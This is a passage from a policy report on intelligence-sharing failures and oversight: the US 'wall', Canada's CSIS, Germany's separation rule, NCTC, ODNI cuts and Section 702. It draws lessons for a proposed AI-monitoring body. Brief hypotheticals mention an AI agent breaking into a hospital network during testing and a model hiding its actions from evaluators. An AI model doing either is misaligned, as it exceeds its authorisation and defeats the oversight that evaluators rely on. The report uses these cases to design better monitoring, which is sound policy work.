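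In practice, the FBI shared far less information with prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood the procedures almost at once. The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review made itself the only channel to prosecutors, although the procedures gave it no such role. It threatened to stop taking the FBI's applications to court if it could not control what was shared. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper".

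The 1995 procedures covered only contacts between agents and prosecutors, but agents came to believe they could not share wiretap information with FBI colleagues on criminal cases, even those on the same squad. Later, many thought the ban covered all intelligence, including CIA and NSA reports that had nothing to do with the surveillance court. People called this collection of rules and misunderstandings "the wall". Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that officials were routinely ignoring the purpose of the procedures.

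The misreading was predictable because agents could lose a wiretap or a promotion by sharing too much, and they would probably never find out what their colleagues could have done with information they held back.

### What the wall kept apart in 2001

The best-known case concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes how the FBI realised in late August 2001 that Mihdhar had entered the United States. A New York agent working on the criminal case over the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole offered to look for him. FBI headquarters refused because the information came from intelligence, and the agent replied angrily that people would one day die because of the wall. The FBI gave the search to an inexperienced intelligence agent as a routine task.

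The refusal was a mistake even under the rules of the time. The NSA had already agreed to share its information with the criminal investigator, and he could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case. Nobody can know whether he would have found the two men in the two weeks that remained, but he had better tools and more experience than the agent assigned to the search.

The wall was only part of the problem, and freer sharing would not have fixed the other failings. The CIA had known since January 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not put him on a watch list until August 2001. The FBI could not search its own records properly. The 9/11 Commission also concluded that domestic agencies "never mobilized in response to the threat" that summer and had no plan for doing so.

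A former official writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the commission was too lenient toward the surveillance court, which had enforced the wall aggressively. He is partly right, because fear of the court was one reason officials read the procedures so strictly. But people at the FBI kept the criminal agent out of the search because they had misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

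### The appeal ruling of 2002

In October 2001 Congress relaxed the 1978 act. It was now enough for foreign intelligence to be "a significant purpose" of a wiretap, and intelligence agents could consult prosecutors. The surveillance court still tried to preserve much of the wall. In May 2002 it barred prosecutors from recommending that intelligence wiretaps be started or extended. It also told the Justice Department to invite lawyers from the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review to agents' meetings with prosecutors, a rule the government called a "chaperone requirement".

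The government appealed, and on 18 November the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review overturned these restrictions in *In re: Sealed Case* (2002). It was the first decision by the court, which had existed since 1978. The judges found that the act had never required a wall. They reasoned that spying and terrorism are crimes, so prosecuting a spy is one way to protect the country from him. They also thought that judging an investigation by which office led it would punish cooperation and cause "dangerous confusion".

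The government still may not use an intelligence wiretap solely to punish someone for past crimes, or to investigate an unrelated ordinary crime. A bank robbery that terrorists commit to pay for a bomb counts as part of the terrorism, but the FBI cannot tap a suspected spy's phone to prove that he also cheated on his taxes. However, the government satisfies the first limit as long as it has a realistic option other than prosecution, which it nearly always will at the start of an investigation.

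Only the government was a party to the case, though the judges accepted written arguments from civil liberties groups and defence lawyers. The judges admitted that the constitutional question had no definitive answer. The ACLU, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the government could use the act mainly for law enforcement, but the Court declined to hear the case.

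The ruling also contains evidence that the wall did not reliably keep intelligence and criminal work apart. The surveillance court had complained that FBI affidavits from 1997 to 2001 wrongly described what agents had shared with criminal investigators. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review thought confusion over the procedures might be partly to blame.

### Canada's split of 1984

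Canada went further than the United States by moving security intelligence out of the police. The Security Service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had often used illegal methods to fight separatist violence in Quebec. In 1972 its officers burned down a barn to prevent a meeting of suspected militants. In 1973 they secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a lawful party that won the provincial election three years later.

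The McDonald Commission, a public inquiry that began in 1977, recommended a civilian agency in 1981. An earlier commission had made a similar recommendation in 1969, but the government kept the Security Service inside the police. In 1984 Parliament created the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which could not arrest people. The law defined the threats that CSIS could investigate and excluded lawful protest and dissent unless connected with one of them. It also required CSIS to get a judge's warrant for intrusive methods and set up a review committee.

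CSIS did not immediately lose the habits of the old Security Service, because most of its first staff came from there. In 1987 its director resigned after the agency admitted using a seriously inaccurate affidavit to get a warrant. The government then closed the branch that watched supposed subversives, which the review committee had criticised. Outside checks brought about much of this change. Moving the same officers to a new agency would not by itself have exposed the affidavit or closed the branch.

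The split contributed to failures in the Air India case. In June 1985, less than a year after CSIS opened, a bomb destroyed Air India Flight 182 and killed 329 people. CSIS had been tapping the phone of the leading suspect, a Sikh militant in British Columbia, but it erased most of the recordings because it did not consider them evidence. The RCMP did not pass on a warning from the airline about bombs with timers. A public inquiry under John Major, a retired Supreme Court judge, reported in 2010 that the two organisations had shared information badly both before and after the attack. They were arguing over their roles at the time, so Canada's handling of the change was probably at fault as well as the split itself.

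In 2015 Parliament let the Canadian Security Intelligence Service disrupt threats as well as report them, although it still has no law enforcement powers. The change weakens the protection against abuse, because a service that only collects information has to persuade somebody else to act, and that person may ask whether the evidence is any good.

### Germany's rule against borrowing

Germany separates intelligence from policing most strictly. In April 1949 the Allied military governors allowed the future West German government to set up an office to collect information on subversion, provided it had no police authority, because they did not want another Gestapo. The resulting domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, has no police powers to arrest, search or interrogate people, and the government may not make it part of a police force.

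German law also deals with the trick that the American drug investigators used. The intelligence service may not ask the police to do something on its behalf that it has no power to do itself. For example, it has no power to search a suspect's flat, so it may not ask a police officer to look inside for it.

The separation also applies to information. In a 2013 ruling on a counterterrorism database shared by police and intelligence agencies, the Federal Constitutional Court held that intelligence agencies may collect information more freely than the police because they cannot act on it directly. Passing that information to the police for operational use therefore requires an especially important reason. The ruling avoids the misunderstanding behind the American wall, since it allows sharing for serious threats and explains why lesser ones do not qualify. Officials must still decide, often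 in a hurry, which threats are serious enough.

Germany's separation of intelligence from policing has not kept its domestic intelligence service out of lawful politics. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the service had violated the constitution by monitoring Bodo Ramelow, a left-wing politician, for years. The separation limited what officials could do to Ramelow, who faced no arrest or search, but it did not stop the service from keeping a file on an elected representative.

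German agencies have also missed serious threats. A neo-Nazi group, the National Socialist Underground, murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, and the authorities did not identify it until 2011. A parliamentary inquiry found that police and intelligence agencies had shared information poorly. The police had also looked for suspects among the victims' families, and the intelligence agencies had been too protective of their far-right informants. The separation rule does not deserve most of the blame, because it did not forbid agencies to share evidence of murder.

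### Conditions that made a difference

Separation seems to limit the harm an agency can do more than the number of people it watches. CSIS and the German service could keep files on lawful activists but could not arrest them. That limit is worth having, though it would not have helped the people whose telegrams the NSA copied or whose marriages the FBI tried to destroy. Laws that defined what an agency could investigate, and outsiders who could check its files, gave better protection against needless surveillance.

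Separation also fails if agencies can use each other's powers. A law on AI monitoring might let CAISI test models but forbid it to read users' conversations. If CAISI could ask the NSA to obtain those conversations, the ban would have little effect. Congress could copy the German rule and bar bodies that monitor developers from requesting information they could not lawfully collect themselves.

Most of the harm came from people withholding information they wrongly believed they could not share. A CAISI evaluator could make the same mistake. If an agent broke into a hospital's network during a test, the evaluator might hesitate to call the FBI because companies give CAISI access on the understanding that it is not a regulator. The law should state that the evaluator may report an immediate danger to life without asking permission, and should protect the evaluator's job if the report is wrong.

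## What reorganising intelligence after 2001 achieved

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress and President George W. Bush created new bodies to make American agencies combine what they knew about terrorists. People who want to strengthen CAISI or found an AI regulator similarly hope that a better-designed organisation will do better work. The intelligence reforms are a good test of that hope because they began more than twenty years ago.

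| | Homeland security intelligence office | National Counterterrorism Center | Director of National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal origin | Statute, 2002 | Executive order, then statute, 2004 | Statute, 2004 |
| Purpose | Combine all information on terrorist threats to the country | Analyse all terrorism intelligence except the purely domestic kind | Lead the intelligence agencies and advise the president |
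| Powers | Can collect openly or from public sources | Can assign tasks to agencies but not direct operations | Sets priorities and standards but runs no operations |
| Money | A share of the national intelligence budget, which the director now oversees | Part of the director's own office | Draws up the national intelligence budget but can move only small sums |
| Access to data | A legal right to other agencies' terrorism reports | Direct use of other agencies' databases | A legal right to all national intelligence |

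### The homeland security office and its rival

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and gave it an intelligence office, now called the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. The office was supposed to receive information from different agencies and work out whether, taken together, it pointed to an attack. For example, a customs officer might notice a man photographing a port, the FBI might have a file on his cousin, and the CIA might know whom he had met abroad.

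Congress left the CIA and the FBI outside the Department of Homeland Security, and they kept their files and their best analysts. The department's new intelligence office could legally demand their reports on terrorism, but it had to know what to ask for.

On 28 January 2003, four days after the Department of Homeland Security formally came into existence, President Bush announced a Terrorist Threat Integration Center to do much the same intelligence work. It opened in May under the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described both bodies as attempts to give the government the central place for analysis it lacked. The agencies did not set out in writing who was responsible for what until April 2004, after two senators had asked them to.

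The rival had practical advantages over the homeland security office. Agencies lent it analysts who could search their home agencies' databases, whereas the office had about two dozen analysts in June 2003 and no secure space for more. But the rival also gave good analysts a reason not to work at the office.

The main job left to the homeland security office was exchanging information with states, cities and companies. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee studied 13 months of reports drafted by the office's staff at "fusion centers", where they worked alongside local police, and found that much of the reporting was late, poor or unrelated to terrorism. The department had cancelled nearly a third of the drafts, some because they were useless and others because they might have broken its rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

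In July 2020, during protests at a federal courthouse in Portland, Oregon, the office sent out reports on two journalists who had published leaked documents about its work. It also compiled files on people arrested at the protests. After the Washington Post revealed the reports on journalists, the acting secretary stopped them and reassigned the office's acting head. A review by the department's lawyers later described badly trained staff and pressure from the office's leaders to link protesters to an organised left-wing movement.

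The rule confining the office to open sources did not prevent the reports on the journalists, which relied on their public posts. Limiting the office's purposes would have been more useful than limiting its methods. The office may have produced the reports partly because it had a broad remit and few secrets of its own and was looking for work, but the administration also wanted evidence against left-wing groups.

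Six months later the office made the opposite mistake. Before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, its staff saw threats online but issued no intelligence reports on them. The department's inspector general found that some staff had become hesitant after the criticism over Portland, much as FBI agents had once become too cautious about the wall.

### The counterterrorism center and the bomber it missed

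Bush replaced the Terrorist Threat Integration Center with the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in August 2004, and Congress wrote the new center into law that December. The 9/11 Commission had wanted the center to plan joint operations as well as analyse intelligence, but Congress gave it narrower powers. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), the center can assign roles to other agencies but "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations". For example, it could decide that the FBI should look into a suspect's American contacts, but could not order agents to follow those contacts.

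The center was much stronger on data. It became the only intelligence agency with access to all the intelligence databases as well as law enforcement information, but in 2009 that access was not enough.

That November, a Nigerian banker told the American embassy in Abuja that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. Embassy officials recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and NCTC decided that the evidence justified only an entry in a general database, which held about half a million names. On Christmas Day the son flew from Amsterdam to Detroit on a valid American visa and tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear, but it failed to explode properly.

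The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identified 14 failures. Several were mundane:

- An FBI analyst could not open the relevant reports because of a mistake in her computer profile.
- The CIA did not distribute one important report until after the attack.
- The NSA had information that partly identified Abdulmutallab but did not submit his details for watchlisting, because its policy was not to submit incomplete identities.

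The committee mainly criticised NCTC for not organising itself to connect the father's warning with the other reports, though it had the information and the responsibility to do so. Its watchlisting staff processed the names they received without doing further research, and its analysts focused mostly on attacks on Americans in Yemen. NCTC told the committee that "no one entity within the IC [intelligence community] has sole responsibility" for connecting separate pieces of intelligence.

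Two Republican members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, found that answer astonishing from an agency Congress had created for that responsibility. They noted that the center's daily reports tracked only the most serious threats and that no single office examined the rest. The center also lacked software that could follow every lead, so analysts had to remember a name or detail from one database while searching another.

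People disagreed about whether this repeated the failure of 2001. Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, said the agencies had shared the intelligence but had not understood it. The former leaders of the 9/11 Commission agreed, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). Senators Chambliss and Burr replied that investigators had found several of the same faults after 2001. Blair was right on the main point, because analysts at both the CIA and NCTC had access to all the relevant reports. But the CIA's late report was a failure to share like those before 2001, and the senators were right that the reform had not settled who was in charge.

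As the committee acknowledged, hindsight makes the task look easier than it was, because the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands. In 2010 the center set up a group of analysts to pursue obscure leads. Two years later, the government also responded to the failure to use its data by letting the center keep more of it. New guidelines allowed the center to keep some data on Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years, instead of 180 days.

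In August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee called the center "presently the effective organization the American people deserve", despite "some hiccups". Committee members see classified evidence, so their judgement is some evidence that the center is effective. But they concede that many of its successes stay secret, and outsiders cannot check the committee's assessment.

The center's role in domestic work is now in dispute. In *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, his May 2026 testimony to the committee, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman argued that Congress should let the center work on domestic terrorism, with strong safeguards, because foreign and domestic threats have merged. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, thinks the center is already moving into domestic law enforcement in a way that endangers Americans' rights. Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence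 Authorization Act* (2026) reports his objection to a bill that would also end Senate confirmation of the center's director. If the center does take on domestic work, that would be a bad time to weaken the checks on it.

### A director with little control over money or staff

Before 2004 the Director of Central Intelligence advised the president, ran the CIA and was supposed to manage the other intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission thought this was too much for one person and that management of the agencies suffered most. It proposed a national intelligence director with real control over the agencies' budgets and senior appointments.

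The Pentagon stood to lose most from the reorganisation, because it housed the NSA and other large agencies. Its allies in Congress, led by Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, argued that a civilian director might take satellites away from soldiers in battle. To get the bill passed, its sponsors added a clause protecting the authority of department heads.

The director draws up the national intelligence budget, which was $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026. The military has a separate intelligence budget of $31 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. After Congress approves the money, the director needs the White House budget office's approval to move it between agencies. Unless the affected department's head consents, the director must also take less than $150 million a year from any one agency, and less than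 5% of that agency's national intelligence funds. An agency with $10 billion could therefore lose less than 1.5% without that consent. When setting up a new center, the director can transfer up to 100 people to it in its first year. Larger or later transfers depend on procedures agreed with the departments.

A director who thought the NSA was neglecting foreign AI laboratories could therefore make them a priority and ask for more money in the next budget, but he could not quickly reorganise the agency's work around them himself. He would have to persuade the agency's leaders to do it, or get the president to persuade them.

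In 2009 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, wanted to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that normally went to the CIA's local chief. The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, resisted, and the White House sided with him. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) treat this as a blunder that lost Blair's office much of its prestige, since Panetta was an experienced politician who was close to the president. They consider John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, largely successful because he was good at bureaucratic fights. The law had settled little about the director's powers, so the title carried little weight by itself and much depended on who held it.

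### Whether the agencies worked together better

The clearest improvement was in analysis. In 2002 the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and policymakers could not easily see how weak the evidence was. The director's office later required all agencies to use the same standards and terms for probability, which made their conclusions easier to compare. Curlee and Feinberg call the gain modest and point out that the CIA analyst Sherman Kent had set out similar principles in 1949. Curlee spent twenty years at the CIA, which may affect her view of an office created to supervise it, but she and Feinberg credit directors where they think it is deserved.

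The House Intelligence Committee believes that better intelligence sharing helped catch people in the United States who were in contact with foreign terrorist groups. But in September 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee found that intelligence across federal, state and local agencies was "often present but not integrated or shared", according to JNS's *Oct. 7 reshaped US terror threat landscape, new House report says*.

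No attack on the scale of 2001 has followed the reforms, but nobody can say how much the new offices contributed to that. Such attacks are rare, and the government also strengthened cockpit doors, fought al-Qaeda abroad and spent far more on security. Hoffman adds that better organisation cannot help if leaders do not act. By his count, the warning Bush received in August 2001 about Osama bin Laden was the thirty-sixth that year.

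### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to shrink her office and return it to its "core mission of intelligence integration and oversight" (ODNI, *ICYMI*, 2025). The plan aimed to cut staff from 2,000 to about 1,300, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the office had outgrown its mandate and that many staff on loan should return to their home agencies.

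The case for a smaller office was reasonable, since some of its centers arguably duplicated work at the CIA and FBI. But Gabbard had also created a task force to remove political bias, and it started a feud with the CIA. By June 2026 the CIA had stopped contributing to some joint assessments, according to *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*, a Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review. The cuts were supposed to restore coordination, but the office was failing to provide it.

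Bill Pulte, who became acting director that month, cut further. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reported in July that congressional aides estimated the office was little more than half its former size. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, had lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia and China. The cuts largely spared NCTC. Later in July, Pulte announced another 30% cut, according to The Record, which notes that staff numbers are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the announced cuts overlap.

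Jay Clayton, who took over on 3 August, has reversed some of this. He has resumed briefings to Congress and in effect disbanded a declassification team that kept clashing with the CIA, according to a New York Times report relayed by Interfax in *NYT сообщила о реформах в Нацразведке США для восстановления традиционных функций*. His predecessors had sent staff back to their agencies, and in November he was asking some of them to return, according to an NBC News report relayed by Lynch (2026) in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*.

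Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence because the old Director of Central Intelligence had three jobs. Clayton, who holds the new post, now has three as well. He also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and he became acting National Cyber Director in November, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

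### Why the Commission rejected an American MI5

Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, collects information on terrorists and spies but cannot arrest them. After 2001 some Americans wanted a similar agency to take over this work from the FBI, whose agents had built their careers on criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission decided against it in 2004 for several reasons:

- A new agency outside the Justice Department might be harder to supervise legally, and any abuses could cause a backlash that made useful intelligence harder to collect.
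- Setting it up would distract the officials in charge of counterterrorism while the danger was high, and would add another organisation that had to share information.
- The FBI already had 28,000 employees, 56 field offices, a network of informants and working relationships with local police.
- Terrorism cases quickly become criminal cases, and with the wall gone, one agency could choose between watching a suspect and arresting him.

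The Commission also thought its other proposals made an American MI5 unnecessary, because a strong director and NCTC would set standards for the FBI's intelligence work. Congress then gave both less power than the Commission had asked for. The recommendation also depended on the FBI making an all-out effort to change, which it has only partly done. Hoffman told the House Intelligence Committee that the FBI had still not fully integrated agents and analysts in its field offices, and had cut training for new agents from 21 weeks to 16.

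Even so, the Commission was probably right about the drawbacks of starting again. The homeland security office had a department's backing and a clear legal mandate but still lost its main job to a rival before it could hire enough analysts.

### Zegart on why agencies are badly designed

The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart had offered an explanation for such weak designs in *Flawed by Design* (1999). She argued that national security agencies are often built to fail at their official purpose because their designers have other interests. Existing agencies fight hard against a newcomer that might take their money or independence. Members of Congress gain few votes by resisting these agencies, since hardly any voters or lobby groups care how intelligence agencies are organised. Presidents care more, but they have limited time and need the existing agencies' help.

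Her main example was the CIA. In 1947 the Army, the Navy and the FBI wanted to keep their own intelligence work, so the law made the CIA responsible for coordinating them without giving it the power to do so. The 2004 reform looks very similar, because in both cases the military kept its agencies and a new official got an impressive title but only a vague mandate.

In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart asked why the CIA and FBI had adapted so little to terrorism after the Cold War. She found that 268 of the 340 recommendations for improving intelligence that expert studies made between 1991 and 2001 led to no action. She blamed the habits of large organisations, the division of power within the government and politicians' incentives.

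Some of those recommendations may have deserved to fail. Her theory also explains why reform stalls better than why it sometimes happens. Congress passed the 2004 law less than five months after the Commission reported, partly because victims' families lobbied for it relentlessly. Intelligence reform normally lacks such an organised, sympathetic group of supporters.

An AI monitoring body would face pressure from more directions. The NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House have already fought over who should test models. Unlike with most intelligence agencies, rich companies would also try to influence the body's design, and they would probably follow the process more closely than the public would.

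### What the cases suggest for monitoring AI

Congress should require one named body to connect reports about AI developers, including reports that look unimportant. A developer might tell Commerce about a strange login on the same day that CAISI saw a model hide its actions in a test. Giving both reports to every agency would achieve little if each agency assumed that another was comparing them. The named body would need someone to compare reports full-time, using software that could search all of them at once.

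A law that creates a body should specify which existing work that body replaces. President George W. Bush set up a second center for threat analysis without closing or redefining the first, and the agencies spent more than a year sorting out the overlap. Executive Order 14409 made the same mistake with CAISI's testing.

Staff on loan are useful at the start because they bring knowledge and access to their own agencies' data, but they also make an office easy to dismantle. Gabbard and Pulte could return many of them to their agencies without firing them, and Clayton then had to ask for them back. Permanent staff would make an AI monitor harder to dismantle. But the director's office lost almost half its people without Congress voting to shrink it, even though it had a statute, its own budget and a Senate-confirmed head. A law establishing CAISI should therefore set a minimum number of staff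 and require officials to report any cuts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Terrorists hide, and there may be thousands of possible suspects, whereas frontier developers are a handful of well-known companies. A government that wants to know how one of them trained a model can ask, or pass a law requiring it to answer. NCTC had to find one dangerous man among half a million names, but CAISI's main difficulty is understanding a few very complicated systems, and combining more databases would do little to help with that.

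The companies' work is also lawful and, in most people's view, useful. Counterterrorism agencies collect information secretly because suspects would change their plans if they knew. The government often wants a developer to change its plans, so telling the company about a problem is usually the best way to fix it. Secret collection would damage the trust that leads developers to report accidents. It would also be unfair to keep files on thousands of engineers because one of their models might be dangerous.

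The comparison with counterterrorism is closer for foreign spies trying to steal a model, or criminals using one to plan an attack. These people hide, and clues about them may be scattered among a developer's security team, the FBI and the NSA. Congress could allow counterterrorism methods in these cases but not in ordinary safety reviews. It would need to put that boundary in writing, because otherwise a company that reports a break-in could find its own staff under investigation.

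## Whether committees, courts and inspectors can check secret work

A written limit on secret collection protects people only if somebody outside the agency can find out when officials break it. Journalists, ordinary courts and the people affected can discover violations in most government work, but they rarely see classified files. Four kinds of American institutions can see at least some of those files.

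| Body | What it sees | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Budgets, briefings and documents they know to ask for | Mostly after an operation has begun | Nothing at once, though Congress can withhold money or change the law |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The government's applications, and violations that officials report | Before surveillance starts, and again at renewal | Any surveillance that needs its approval |
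| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Usually afterwards | Nothing; they report to the agency's head and to Congress |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones | Usually while a programme is running | Nothing; it gives advice |

### The intelligence committees

Congress created the two intelligence committees after the Church Committee's inquiry. They have cleared staff, can issue subpoenas and write the annual bill that authorises the agencies' budgets. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed". According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Justice Department must also send Congress, within 45 days, any surveillance court opinion that contains a significant new interpretation of the law. But members cannot ask about a programme they don't know exists.

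When the president orders a covert action, a secret operation to influence events abroad, he may in extraordinary circumstances report it to only eight members of Congress: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. This makes leaks less likely, but the eight usually cannot consult their staff or colleagues.

After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration used similar briefings for a programme in which the NSA intercepted some Americans' international calls and emails without court orders. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without advice. He kept a copy in a secure room. The programme continued, and the *New York Times* revealed it to the public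 in December 2005.

Even a fully briefed committee member may be unable to tell the public what they know. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so.

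### The surveillance court

The Chief Justice selects the eleven federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They can refuse, limit or end surveillance, which makes the court the only one of the four bodies with a direct veto. Normally only the government's lawyers appear before them, so nobody argues for the person whose phone the FBI wants to tap, and that person does not know about the hearing.

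Between 1979 and 2012 the government made about 33,900 applications for surveillance orders, and the court refused 11. The low number of refusals is weaker evidence than critics claim that the court is a rubber stamp, because judges often make officials rewrite or withdraw an application before ruling on it. The court kept count for three months in 2013 and found that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the government's submissions.

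More seriously, judges cannot easily tell when the government has left something out. In 2016 and 2017 they approved four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email about Page's past contact with the CIA. A lawyer for Page could have pointed some of this out at the time.

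Since 2015 the court has been able to call on outside advisers with security clearances. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) explains that they may argue for privacy or help judges with technical questions. In 2018 advisers proposed that FBI agents write down why they were searching for an American's messages, and the government later adopted the idea. But advisers mostly work on questions of law, and they too depend on the facts the government supplies.

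### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors can read files and interview staff, so they can discover things that judges and committees miss, as the Page case shows. They cannot order anyone to stop, and the heads of some departments, including Defense and Justice, can block an investigation on national security grounds, though they have to tell Congress.

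In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors because he could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule may make a president explain why he is removing an inspector, but it does not stop him from doing so.

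The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, and his office later published the most detailed public review of the FBI's searches.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and advises on whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Its best-known work concerns the phone records that Wyden asked about. The NSA was collecting the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The surveillance court had been approving this collection since 2006, and Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013.

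In January 2014 the board concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The board deserves credit for testing claims that the committees and the court had largely accepted, but it began its review only after the leak.

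In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a judge ruled in May that their dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress will find it harder to protect such members from dismissal.

### FBI searches for Americans' messages

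Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act offers the best public test of these bodies, because the government has published figures for several years. The law, which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The court approved the general rules once a year, and officials chose the targets, about 350,000 of them in 2025.

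Suppose the NSA is reading the email of an engineer in Shanghai because it thinks he works for a hacking unit. If he corresponds with a researcher at an American AI company, the NSA will collect her side of the conversation too. An FBI agent could then search for her name and read the messages without a warrant. But the FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025.

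An FBI agent who runs a search must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how agents came to ignore these rules. The Justice Department's auditors found few problems until about 2016, then many. Some agents thought they could look people up just to see whether the data contained anything bad about them. Agents could also run many searches at once with a tool called a batch job, so one such mistake could produce thousands of improper searches.

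In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The FBI promised changes, but the violations continued. Agents improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a reference article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022.

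Many agents did not know they were searching this data. The FBI's software included it unless they opted out, because its designers feared that agents would otherwise miss a threat.

The main reforms came in stages:

- In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed its software to leave the data out unless an agent chose to include it. Large batch jobs also began to need a lawyer's approval.
- That autumn, agents had to explain each search for an American in their own words instead of picking a reason from a menu.
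- From March 2022 they needed the deputy director's approval to search for politicians or journalists.
- In June 2023 the FBI introduced growing penalties for repeated careless searches.
- In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American beforehand, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

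The government's older count of the searches includes repeats, while its newer count includes each name, phone number or other identifier only once.

| Year to November | All searches | Different search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | About 3 million |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | — | 57,094 |
| 2024 | — | 5,518 recorded |
| 2025 | — | 7,413 recorded |

The 2021 figure was unusually high because about 1.9 million of that year's searches came from one investigation of foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. Even without those, the number of searches fell by more than 80% in 2022. The new software setting, which stopped agents from searching by accident, was probably the main reason, though the other changes of 2021 would have helped. The setting was easy to introduce and took effect almost three years before Congress acted.

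The quality of the searches improved too. The inspector general found that most violations after the 2024 law were mistakes such as typing errors. Reason (2026) reports that the privacy board found 98.5% compliance with the rules on searches for Americans.

These results leave out an unknown number of searches. According to *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, published by Just Security, an FBI filtering tool let agents open a foreign target's messages and choose from a list of people who had been in touch with him. Choosing an American's name brought up her messages, just as a search would. The FBI did not count this as a search, so agents probably did not get approval and nobody audited what they did. Justice Department officials learned of the tool in August 2024, but the FBI did not switch it off until early 2025. The officials told the court that they had no historical data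 to check whether agents had used it properly.

In January 2026, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, told Congress that the true number of searches "may be much higher" (Goitein 2026). Her criticism is fair. According to the Brennan Center, a secret court ruling in March 2026 reportedly found that the FBI had been using another, similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

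Some FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they worried that agents might be avoiding searches they should make, and so might miss a threat. That would resemble the excessive caution that followed the "wall" of the 1990s.

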